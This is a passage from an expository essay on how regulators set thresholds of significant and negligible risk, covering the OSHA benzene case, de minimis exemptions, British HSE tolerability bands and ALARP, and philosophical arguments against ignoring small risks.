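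The plurality did not make this conversion, nor did it rule that two deaths in six years were too few to matter. It acknowledged that OSHA might have thought saving two lives every six years justified the standard. The agency lost because it had never made that finding and had instead said that it must choose the most protective level regardless.

The witness's estimate deserved little confidence. He called his data "lousy" and his result "slightly better than a guess". A quarter of the workers in the main leukaemia study had never been traced, and he assumed that they were all alive and would never develop the disease. OSHA had a far stronger basis for some of its earlier standards. For coke ovens, it had calculated more than 200 extra deaths a year among 21,000 workers, or about 1 in 100 every year, which is large enough to classify as significant without a precise threshold.

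### How the upper pole became OSHA's benchmark

The plurality offered 1 in 1,000 only as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might consider significant, but OSHA later adopted it as a working benchmark, measured over a 45-year career. According to *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Callahan and Sexton, 2007), the decision gave "a major push" to risk assessment across federal agencies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020), an advocacy group, calls the decision a landmark victory for supporters of numerical estimates and says OSHA had fervently resisted the requirement.

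OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit for benzene in 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk. It calculated that exposure over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at 10 ppm and about 10 at 1 ppm. Both sides in the benzene case could find support in this. OSHA had produced the kind of estimate that Marshall feared was impossible, but the 10 ppm limit had stayed in force for seven more years, at an estimated risk far above the one in a thousand that the plurality had given as an example of a significant risk.

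Even at 1 ppm, the estimated risk was ten times OSHA's benchmark. The benchmark determines when OSHA may regulate a risk, and feasibility determines how strictly it can do so. The benzene case had left open whether the agency must also weigh costs against benefits, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in a 1981 case about cotton dust that it need not. When a risk is close to the benchmark, a small change in the estimate can therefore make the difference between the strictest feasible limit and no limit at all.

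OSHA has also declined to set an exposure limit for lack of evidence. In 1985 it considered the dust in cottonseed mills, which medical experts agreed was biologically active, much like the dust in textile mills. According to a Justice Department brief, OSHA found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce. The experts had unanimously recommended medical surveillance, partly to protect the most susceptible workers and partly to gather the missing evidence, and OSHA required it. The plurality in the benzene case had suggested a similar use of health checks, since checking workers exposed below a limit can show whether the agency set it too high.

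OSHA still uses the significance test. In July 2025 it published 25 proposed rules and one final rule intended to reduce regulation, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *OSHA’s Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025). One proposal would repeal the standard for lighting on construction sites because it "does not reduce a significant risk to workers", according to Haynes Boone's *OSHA Issues Wave of Rules*. OSHA still calls poor lighting an obvious hazard, but it expects employers to correct it without the standard because people need light to work well.

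That argument concerns how much protection the standard adds rather than how large the hazard is. It has some basis in the benzene case, where Powell wrote that a stricter limit must significantly reduce the hazard. But it depends on predicting how employers will behave once the standard is gone, and the standard is meant for employers who would not provide good lighting without it.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 has also spread to state regulation. In November 2026 a California board proposed a much lower limit on workers' exposure to trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. The board estimates that the change would cut workers' lifetime cancer risk from 106 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). Here 1 in 1,000 is the risk that would remain after a very large reduction, whereas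 in the benzene case it was a risk that a reasonable person might want to reduce. The use of the one-in-a-million figure changed in a similar way at Superfund sites.

The Toxic Substances Control Act uses a different test, under which the EPA decides whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable" risk. In 2024 the EPA banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, another solvent, and put strict controls on the rest. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the rule and the EPA's finding of unreasonable risk (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) notes that the court rejected the EPA's legal reasoning and its use of evidence but did not settle every question about the solvent's dangers. The rule's bans and exposure limits no longer apply while the agency reconsiders.

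### Permission to ignore trifles

Under the benzene case, OSHA may not regulate a risk until it has shown that the risk is significant. A separate doctrine allows agencies to exempt trivial cases from a law. The leading case is *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the EPA's exemption of some sources of air pollution from parts of a Clean Air Act permit process. The court found the agency's reasoning faulty but held that most regulatory laws allow de minimis exemptions, because Congress rarely means to compel pointless effort.

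The court kept this power narrow. An agency may use it only where it shows that applying the law would achieve little or nothing. If the law would do some real good, the agency may not grant an exemption merely because it thinks the cost too high, unless the particular statute allows it to weigh costs against benefits. Under this test, an agency could exempt a factory whose emissions would make no meaningful difference to the air, but not one whose emissions caused modest harm that was very expensive to prevent.

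Agencies still use the power. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Ober v. Whitman* (2001), another appeals court allowed the EPA to exempt small sources of particle pollution around Phoenix. The court noted that nothing in the Clean Air Act expressly prohibited the exemption.

Where Congress has left no such room, even a minute risk is too large. The Delaney Clause has a counterpart for colourings, and in the 1980s the FDA tried to read a de minimis exception into it. The agency approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in animals, estimating the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. If 240 million people had used the second dye all their lives, the chance of it causing even one cancer would have been about 1 in 80.

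In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted that the risks were tiny but still ruled against the FDA. Congress had prohibited any colouring found to cause cancer, and the judges thought the wording too rigid to allow an exception. The dye with a 1-in-19-billion cancer risk was therefore illegal, even though that risk was far smaller than the plurality's example of a clearly insignificant risk.

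*Les v. Reilly* (1992) extended this result to pesticides. The EPA had allowed residues of four carcinogenic pesticides in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. A federal appeals court in California held that the Delaney Clause made no exception for negligible risks, and that only Congress could add one. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which leaves room for very small risks.

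The courts in these cases disagreed about who had the authority to ignore small risks, not about whether such risks matter. An agency that wants a de minimis exemption is safest if the law already provides one, because judges may refuse to add it later even when everyone accepts that the risk is tiny.

### Who has to prove what

OSHA must prove that a risk is significant before it can regulate, while an agency that wants a de minimis exemption must prove that a risk is trivial. For many risks, the evidence is too weak to prove either, so whether they are regulated depends on who bears the burden of proof.

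Under the benzene case, the regulator must show that a risk is significant. The plurality called this normal, because whoever proposes a rule usually has to justify it. But it acknowledged that Congress sometimes reverses the burden, as it did for pesticides, where manufacturers must establish that their products remain safe. OSHA had tried to reverse it for benzene without permission from Congress and, by the plurality's account, had given the industry the "concededly impossible" task of proving that a safe level existed. AI developers face the same choice when they write their own frameworks. They can let a model go ahead until someone shows that it is dangerous, or they can require themselves to show that it is safe first.

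The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. If a regulator must prove danger, companies have little reason to pay for studies that might reveal it, even though they usually know the most about their own products and can test them most easily. If companies must prove safety, they have a strong reason to run tests, but also to design tests that are unlikely to find a problem. The regulator then has to check the quality of the tests as well as their results.

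The burden of proof often decides the outcome when evidence is thin, but it should rarely do so when evidence is good. The likelier error is leaving a dangerous substance in use if the regulator bears the burden, and restricting a harmless one if the manufacturer does. Which error is worse depends on how much harm a dangerous substance would do before anyone noticed, whether people could undo that harm, and what they would lose by going without a harmless substance.

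Suppose a chemical gives leukaemia to an extra 1 in 1,000 workers over a career, and researchers follow 600 exposed workers for the rest of their lives. On average they would find 0.6 extra cases, and the chance of finding none is about 55 per cent. If they found none, a regulator who had to prove danger would have no evidence from the study, and the chemical would stay in use. A manufacturer who had to prove safety could not rely on the same result, even if the chemical were harmless, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 would produce it more often than not.

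## Bands of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned in England. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and nuclear safety, should "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power stations. Until then, experts had mostly kept these questions to themselves. Some thought the numbers were too difficult for the public, and others feared that open discussion would only provoke objections. Layfield wanted evaluations of risk to be based on public opinion, and he thought people had too little information to form an opinion.

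HSE responded with guidelines for the general public, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It revised them in 1992 after another inquiry, this one into a proposed station at Hinkley Point. The guidelines sort risks into three bands. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and in ordinary circumstances no benefit can justify it. A risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually press for further reductions. A risk between the limits is tolerable, which HSE distinguished from acceptable. People live with a tolerable risk for some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under review and reduces it further where possible. OSHA has a single benchmark, whereas HSE has two limits that are far apart, and between them it demands more effort to reduce larger risks. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme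 to the other hazards HSE regulates.

### Where the limits came from

HSE set the upper limit for workers at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death a year because this was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and smaller groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. This reasoning has a weakness, since people may accept a dangerous job when they have few others to choose from.

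The limit affected nuclear workers. HSE estimated that each millisievert, the usual unit of radiation dose, adds a 5-in-100,000 chance of fatal cancer, so a dose of 20 millisieverts in a year carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. The law still allowed 50, a risk of 1 in 400, but scientists had recently revised their estimates of the harm from radiation, and new official guidance lowered the maximum to 20. Workers at power stations usually received less than 2.

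HSE set the limit for members of the public ten times lower than for workers, at 1 in 10,000 a year. Workers know the risks of their jobs and have some choice about taking them, while people who live near a plant have no such choice and some are unusually susceptible to harm. The factor of ten is a round number, although the resulting limit happens to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

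Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE declined to impose this on every large plant but adopted it as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, where it was "broadly achievable and measurable". The benchmark therefore reflects what engineers can achieve in a new design, and HSE did not expect every older station to match it.

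The lower limit is a risk of death of 1 in a million a year, for both workers and the public. HSE chose it because it adds very little to the ordinary risks of life. In 2001 HSE compared it with the risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime and is ten thousand times larger.

### "Not altogether negligible"

In the 1992 text, HSE described an annual risk of one in a million, about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home, as "not altogether negligible". Its example of a risk people do treat as negligible was death by lightning, at one in ten million. HSE argued that a one-in-a-million risk does not worry people or change their behaviour, but only if there is some benefit and "proper precautions are taken".

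The condition matters because precautions are often the reason a risk is so low. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, which is below the lower limit. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped simple safety checks on gas heating. Their tenants faced a higher risk than average, and the average would presumably have risen if every landlord had stopped checking.

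The legal duty to reduce risk also applies below one in a million. HSE will not usually ask for more, but employers must still make any improvement they easily can. The lower limit is therefore only partly a de minimis threshold, because it lets employers stop looking for costly improvements but does not let them drop existing precautions.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In the middle band, employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the duties of mine owners. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

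The burden of proof is thus the reverse of the one in the benzene case, because a British employer must show that a precaution is not worth taking. Showing that it costs more than it saves is not enough.

In most cases inspectors compare an employer's precautions with recognized good practice, without any calculation. Good practice applies whatever the estimated risk. If it calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if someone uses it for only a few minutes. For cases where good practice gives no answer, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* offers two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

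Between these extremes, engineers may compare costs and benefits in money. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, has the rule as a formula. A company need not adopt a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

The factor rises with the risk, but nobody has fixed its value. In 1992 HSE noted that the courts had never defined it and that neither the regulator nor industry had asked them to, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumed a minimum of 1 and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10. It valued each death prevented at about £1.65 million in 2008.

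Economists infer such a value from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, so it is not the price of a life. A value of £1 million, the figure HSE used in 2001, means that the average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death.

Suppose 200 people work at a chemical plant, and each has a 1-in-5,000 chance of dying there every year. A new shutdown system would halve that risk for 25 years at a cost of £3 million. It would prevent 200 × 25 × 1/10,000 = 0.5 deaths, worth £825,000 at the 2008 value, ignoring property damage and the lower weight economists give to future benefits. The cost is about 3.6 times the benefit, so the system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company would have to install it if the disproportion factor for that level of risk were 5, but not if it were 2.

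The same arithmetic complicates HSE's explosion example. If the chance of an explosion were one in a million a year, eliminating that risk for 25 years would prevent 0.00375 expected deaths, a benefit worth about £6,200. The £1 million spent would be about 160 times the benefit. The spending is obviously justified only if the explosion is reasonably likely, or if people give extra weight to disasters.

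HSE treats the calculation as one consideration among several and disregards whether a particular company can afford a measure. The method is still in use, and pipeline operators updated their guide, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP*, in January 2026. HSE is reviewing the ALARP guidelines it wrote for its inspectors in 2001.

### A year or a lifetime

HSE's limits are annual, while the American cancer figures cover a lifetime or a career. The table converts HSE's limits using 45 years for a career and 70 for a lifetime.

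| British limit | Risk of death per year | Accumulated risk | American figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, workers | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 23 over a career | 1 in 1,000 over a career (OSHA's benchmark) |
| Upper limit, public | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 140 over a lifetime | 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime (top of the Superfund range) |
| Benchmark for new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1,400 over a lifetime | none |
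| Broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | about 1 in 14,000 over a lifetime | 1 in a million over a lifetime (FDA) |

HSE's annual risk of one in a million is therefore about 70 in a million over a lifetime, some seventy times the FDA's figure. The two figures measure different risks, so the gap does not prove that Britain is seventy times laxer. The FDA's is a cautious upper estimate of the cancer risk from traces of one drug in food that a whole nation may eat. HSE's covers deaths from any cause connected with an activity, and the duty to take reasonable precautions still applies.

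Risk limits can differ in the harm they cover as well as the period. When HSE advised local authorities on new housing near chemical plants, it also used one in a million a year as its lower limit. But this was the chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, which would injure or severely distress most people but kill only the more susceptible. HSE also estimated that a fatal cancer caused by radiation typically takes about 15 years of life and a fatal accident about 35, although its limits count each as one death.

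### Accidents that kill many people

All of these limits concern the risk to one person. For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE uses a frequency-number (F-N) curve. Analysts list the possible accidents at a site and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. For each number N, they then plot the combined frequency of all accidents that would kill at least N people.

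In 2001 HSE proposed that the risk from any single major industrial activity should be considered intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people have an estimated frequency of more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose a site could have one kind of accident that kills 60 people, with a chance of 1 in 6,000 a year, and another that kills 200, with a chance of 1 in 20,000 a year. Either alone would be within the limit, but their combined frequency is about 1 in 4,600 a year, which is over it.

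The 1 in 5,000 figure comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of petrochemical plants on the Thames. After safety improvements there, experts put the annual chance of an accident with more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries at about 1 in 5,000, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable. A later study of the transport of dangerous substances used Canvey to set a limit of 1 in 5,000 for 500 deaths. The 2001 criterion applies the same frequency to 50 deaths.

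HSE's guidance for chemical inspectors extended the criterion to other death tolls by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The limit is therefore 1 in 50,000 a year for 500 deaths and 1 in 500,000 for 5,000. On this assumption, the 2001 criterion is ten times as strict as the one in the transport study. A steeper line would set even lower limits for larger disasters, to reflect people's special aversion to them. The transport study made no such adjustment.

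Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people a single accident could kill. Suppose an explosion that would kill all 10,000 neighbours of a plant is expected about once in a million years. The risk to each neighbour is only at the edge of the broadly acceptable band. But extending the F-N line to 10,000 deaths also gives a limit of one in a million a year, so the same plant is on the verge of being intolerable.

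HSE gives the example of a supermarket near a chemical plant, at a spot where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. A customer who spends an hour a week in the shop faces only about 1 in 17 million. But the shop is always full, so an accident would be a disaster. HSE therefore treated 100 shoppers at peak times as equivalent to ten houses.

A societal limit cannot replace the individual limits either. A maintenance worker's risk of dying could be 1 in 50 per year without affecting the frequency of accidents that kill 50 people.

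HSE has used its societal criterion more cautiously than its individual limits. The withdrawn guidance for chemical inspectors said that the policy then was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. HSE also warned that the criterion might not suit very different dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, so applying it to AI would be only an analogy.

### Objections and the regulator's answers

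A reactor risk of one in a million a year is too small to measure by observation, so it has to be calculated. In a simplified example from HSE, a reactor's main water pumps fail once in 100 years, and the system that should then shut the reactor down fails once in 100,000 attempts. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If one pump failure in 1,000 had a cause that also disabled the shutdown system, the true risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times higher.

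HSE accepted much of this objection. It wrote that nobody should take a calculated risk of one in a million literally, and that the figure means a chance about a hundred times smaller than familiar ones such as death on the road. It required backup systems that work in different ways, so that one fault would be less likely to disable them all. It was stricter about complex software, because nobody can test every combination of inputs. In 1992 it thought nobody could justify claiming a failure rate for such software lower than one in 10,000 demands.

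When companies use cost-benefit analysis to argue against a precaution, HSE expects them to test whether their conclusion still holds when uncertain inputs, such as accident frequency, are changed. If even a rough likelihood can't be estimated, HSE may assume that the accident will happen and focus on the consequences.

Wide bands also allow for error in risk estimates. The middle band covers a factor of 1,000 for workers and 100 for the public, so an estimate near the middle can be several times too high or too low without changing the band. Near a boundary, an error of that size can change the band. For example, an estimate of 1 in 2 million cannot show that a risk is broadly acceptable if it could be ten times too low.

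Another danger is that companies will treat a limit as a target. An employer whose workers face a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year might point out that this is half the maximum and stop there. HSE answers that the law requires employers to do whatever else is reasonably practicable. It observed that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the annual death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, both far below the limit for workers. But without inspectors who can ask what more an employer could do and insist on a reply, companies might follow only the limit.

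Employers could also try to meet the limit by spreading a risk across more workers. Suppose a job carries a 1-in-200 chance of death a year, five times the limit. If ten workers take turns, each faces a 1-in-2,000 chance, but the expected number of deaths is the same. HSE prevents this by assessing a hypothetical person, who in this case does the job all year. For similar reasons, it rejected a proposal by Barnes to cap the average risk across a plant's workers at 1 in 5,000. A company could lower that average by counting staff who never go near the radiation.

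A company might instead present each unit of a chemical works as a separate activity, with its own allowance for disasters. Under the 2001 criterion, HSE counts all the chemical units one company controls at one location as a single activity. It also counts a whole pipeline or railway line as one activity.

This rule does not limit the total risk from many separate sites. Twenty sites could each have a 1-in-6,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people, and each would pass, but their combined annual chance would be about 1 in 300. In 1988 HSE suggested limiting a whole programme of nuclear reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it had abandoned the idea of a programme-wide limit, partly because nobody knew what risks future designs would carry and partly because decisions about new stations would come one at a time. It preferred a limit for each plant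 and left the total to a broad judgement that would include the benefits of nuclear power. The transport study's committee also considered a national limit but could not decide what level would be intolerable.

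## Whether it is right to ignore small risks

HSE gave up on limiting the total risk from a programme of reactors, so the total could grow even if each plant passed its own test. Philosophers and legal scholars have turned this problem into a general objection to the de minimis principle, the claim that people may leave a risk out of a decision if it is small enough. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish ignoring a risk in this way from accepting it for the sake of a benefit, because someone who applies the principle never weighs the risk.

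The principle has two versions. Let p be some low probability, such as one in a million. Under the zero rule, people treat any outcome less likely than p as if its probability were zero. Under the effort rule, they spend no effort studying or reducing a risk below p, but can still believe the risk exists.

Lundgren and Stefánsson give an example that shows how the two rules differ. A committee is choosing between two playground paints that are alike except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child visits the playground is below p, the paints are equally good under the zero rule. That is plainly wrong, because the safer paint is never worse and might be better. Under the effort rule, the committee should not pay for more research, but if it already knows which paint is safer, it can still choose that one because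 doing so takes no effort.

Someone who followed the zero rule would also accept bad trades. With p at 1 in 50,000, they would take a 1-in-100,000 chance of death in return for a penny. Defenders of the zero rule have to claim that a small chance of death is no worse than none, while defenders of the effort rule only have to claim that looking into such risks usually takes more effort than it is worth.

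### Why moral theories contain no threshold

Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, looked for a moral theory that would justify a threshold for a perfectly rational official with unlimited time, and did not find one. Many economists and philosophers judge a policy by its expected value. If O is some harmful outcome and P is its probability,

value of policy = P × (value if O happens) + (1 − P) × (value if O does not happen)

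As P falls, O counts for proportionately less, but there is no point at which it suddenly stops counting.

Theories of rights look more promising, since it seems odd to say that a careful driver wrongs every pedestrian. Adler's counterexample is a man who, for thrills, plays Russian roulette on someone else with a bomb that has a 1-in-10-million chance of exploding. If the bomb kills the victim, the man has surely wronged him, however small the chance was. Adler argues that the benefits of driving excuse the driver, and that the small size of the risk is not enough on its own.

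He illustrates this with a factory whose polluting process saves $70 million a year compared with a cleaner one but is expected to kill ten people. At $6 million per death, the harm is $60 million. Anyone who believes in a right not to be killed would forbid the process, because the benefit barely exceeds the harm. If the process were a hundred times safer and saved the same amount, the benefit would be more than a hundred times the harm, and the process might be permissible. But if the saving also fell by a factor of a hundred, the process would be as wrong as the original, even though nobody's risk would exceed one in a million.

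If Adler is right, a threshold can only be a shortcut for officials who lack the time and ability to weigh everything.

### Three premises

The argument for such a shortcut is that attention is limited. Suppose an agency is responsible for 1,000 chemicals, and a full assessment of one takes 200 hours while a rough screening takes 2. Assessing them all would take 200,000 hours. If screening clears 950 of them, the agency needs only 2,000 hours for the screening and 10,000 to assess the other 50. If each cleared chemical would kill at most one person in a thousand years, ignoring all 950 would allow at most about one death a year. The threshold is worth having if the agency can prevent more deaths than that with the 188,000 hours it frees up. This is a good argument for the effort rule, but it doesn't justify claiming that the 950 chemicals are harmless.

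The next premise is that estimates of tiny probabilities are unreliable. HSE itself said that nobody should take a calculated risk of one in a million literally. This unreliability supports ignoring small differences between estimates, such as 1 in 10 million and 1 in 20 million, but it counts against trusting a low estimate enough to ignore the risk. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that they have overlooked something that makes the true risk 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times their figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

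The last premise is that without a threshold, very unlikely catastrophes would dominate every decision. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing a quadrillion future people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, so by expected value it matters as much as a disaster that will certainly kill 1,000. Anyone could demand any sum by imagining enough victims. Decision theorists have long discussed a related puzzle, the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payout (half of $2, a quarter of $4), and the number of possible endings is unlimited, so the expected payout is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play.

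Under the zero rule with p at one in a million, only the first 19 endings count, and the game is worth a sensible $19. Lundgren and Stefánsson set this argument aside because infinite games have little practical relevance, but the case of the quadrillion people is finite, so their reason doesn't apply to it. A better reply is that the argument doesn't support a threshold anywhere near one in a million. With p at one in a trillion, the game is worth $39, which is also sensible. Someone could ignore one-in-a-trillion possibilities and still take seriously every risk that a regulator deals with.

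### A one-in-a-million risk to a billion people

Suppose a food additive gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. About 1,000 people would be expected to die. But each person's risk falls below an individual-risk threshold of 1 in 500,000, so under that threshold the risk would be ignored, just as it would be if only one person faced it.

The additive may still be worth having. At £1 million per death prevented, the value HSE used in 2001, a one-in-a-million risk counts as a loss of £1 to each person. If the additive is worth £5 to each of them, its benefits are £5 billion and its harm £1 billion. If it is worth only 10p to each, the harm is ten times the benefit. The ratio would be the same for the hermit, because harm and benefit both grow in proportion to the number of people. But the number of people does affect whether it is worth investigating if the benefit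 exceeds the harm. Spending £1 million to find out is reasonable when £1 billion is at stake, but would be absurd for the hermit's £1. Adler accordingly argues in *Against 'Individual Risk'* that regulators should base their choices on the risk to the whole population, or on some other measure that depends on how many people are exposed.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a similar objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he counts ignoring very small chances among the common mistakes in moral arithmetic. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If there are 100 reactors, each with 1,000 components that each have a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe, people could expect a catastrophe about every ten days. Parfit thought we may ignore a tiny chance when little is at stake, but not when it affects very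 many people or when people will take it very many times.

### How the answer depends on the description

Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed to it a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal cancer. If the threshold is 1 in 50,000, that risk is five times too high to ignore. But suppose the chemical can cause ten kinds of cancer, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. An analyst who assesses each kind separately would find every one below the threshold and ignore the whole risk, even though the chemical is just as dangerous. The analyst could ignore even a certain death this way, by treating each second at which it might occur as a separate risk.

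The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a practical form of this problem when it compared its rules with the EPA's. The NRC (1996) applied its dose limit to each licensed facility or activity, and its commissioners wanted to know whether the EPA applied its range of cancer risks in the same way or to each carcinogen separately. Its staff found that the EPA sometimes took a similar approach and sometimes did not. A site with ten carcinogens could pass if each were assessed separately but fail if their risks were added together.

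Lundgren and Stefánsson's main argument is that separate decisions to ignore a small risk can together permit a death that is practically certain. In a town of 10,000 people, a product that carries a one-in-a-million risk of death would cause an expected 0.01 deaths, which the town might reasonably call negligible. If 1,000 such towns all allow the product on that basis, about ten people are likely to die, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 in 20,000. To avoid this, someone has to apply the de minimis principle to the whole population, now and in the future, and take account of every other risk that people will later add. Nobody has that information, and collecting it would use up the effort that a threshold was supposed to save.

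The demand for complete information is less of a problem for the effort rule than for the zero rule, because an agency with a rough total can still notice when it has ignored too much risk. But the dilemma exposes a defect in thresholds. If each town compared expected harm with expected benefit, the towns' decisions would be consistent with one another, because harms and benefits add up to the same total however they are grouped. A threshold rounds each small loss down to zero before anyone adds them up, so a thousand small losses can count as nothing even when together they make a large one.

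### Choosing the number

Someone who is not persuaded by these cases still has to choose a value for p. Lundgren and Stefánsson report that the philosopher Martin Peterson rejected three ways of choosing it in *What is a de minimis risk?* (2002). One is to ignore a man-made risk that is no greater than the same risk in nature, but some natural risks, such as radon gas in houses, are too serious to ignore. Another is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had done any harm. Peterson answers this with an example from Sven Ove Hansson. Three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, the first from about 0 to 0.5 per cent, the second from 1 to 1.5 and the third from 10 to 10.5. The harm is the same, since each kills about five people in a group of 1,000, but doctors could identify only the first substance's victims. They could tell that the second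 had killed about 5 of the 15 who died, but not which ones, and they could not distinguish the third's effects from chance.

Peterson also rejected any specific number as arbitrary and held that the limit is vague. People can be unsure whether a lifetime risk of one in a million is negligible and still agree that one in a trillion is, much as they can agree that someone is tall without agreeing where tallness begins.

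A vague threshold avoids the objection that any exact number is arbitrary, but Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that even which risks fall clearly above or below it depends on context. If the world held 10^20 people, a one-in-a-trillion risk to each person would kill about 100 million. In a community of 100 people, a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 to each member would probably never kill anyone.

### Attempts to repair the principle

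The obvious fix is to set the threshold on total expected harm, so that an agency might ignore any activity expected to cause fewer than 0.01 deaths a year. The food additive would no longer be exempt, even if its effects were described as ten kinds of cancer, as long as the analyst added them up. But an activity could still be split into parts that each fall below the threshold, and many small activities can add up to a large harm. A thousand activities at 0.009 expected deaths a year each would be expected to kill nine people a year. The agency therefore needs to fix a broad definition of an activity in advance and keep a running total of the expected harm from everything it has exempted.

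A threshold could also fall as severity rises. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 for an accident that kills one person, it could be 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for a thousand, much like the sloping limits that HSE uses for societal risk. For a disaster that killed all 8 billion people, the limit would be 1 in 80 trillion. No method of estimation can show that a probability is that low, so in practice nobody could ever ignore the risk of such a disaster. Some people would welcome that result, but it abandons the argument that a threshold keeps us from basing our decisions on remote catastrophes.

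A third repair bases the threshold on the value of further study. Suppose a chemical has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, that it would do £5 million of harm if it were, and that restricting it would cost £1 million. The expected harm is £100,000, so without more evidence the regulator should leave it in use. A perfectly reliable study would change that decision 2 per cent of the time and save £4 million each time, so it is worth £80,000. The regulator should pay for the study if it costs £50,000, and ignore the risk if the study costs £200,000. This threshold doesn't need a fixed probability, and it fits the purpose of the effort rule better than the other two repairs do.

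Adler objects that to calculate what a study is worth, the regulator must already know how it would respond to each possible result, which requires much of the analysis it was trying to avoid. If it uses a simpler method to decide how much analysis to do, it has to justify that method too. He concludes that some thresholds are probably justified but that nobody has a good way to tell which. An agency could learn something about its threshold from experience, though. If it had cleared 950 chemicals, it could fully assess 20 of them, chosen at random, and see whether several were dangerous.

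Adler also doubts that thresholds keep officials honest. A fixed rule helps if outsiders can easily check whether officials obeyed it, as they can with a speed limit. To check a one-in-a-million threshold, they would have to redo a disputed risk assessment.

Philosophers have proposed repairs that do not rely on probability alone. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as a practical tool and consider how much analysts know as well as the probabilities they assign. A low estimate based on long experience does deserve more trust than the same figure based on guesswork. But requiring good knowledge restricts when people may use a threshold and does not stop well-understood risks from adding up. Lundgren and Stefánsson argued in 2020 that their objections apply at any level of uncertainty for which someone sets a threshold, and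 clarified the argument in a 2022 reply, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes ignoring risks because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. For Smith, an event is abnormal to the extent that it would call for a special explanation. A particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but a win would need no special explanation, so it isn't abnormal. This helps with division, because cutting an ordinary event into many unlikely pieces does not make every piece abnormal. But a threshold on abnormality can still permit the wrong choice of paint. If the chemical would harm a child only if something abnormal happened, the two paints again count as equally good. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject Smith's theory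 partly because it keeps such a threshold.

### Below Regulatory Concern

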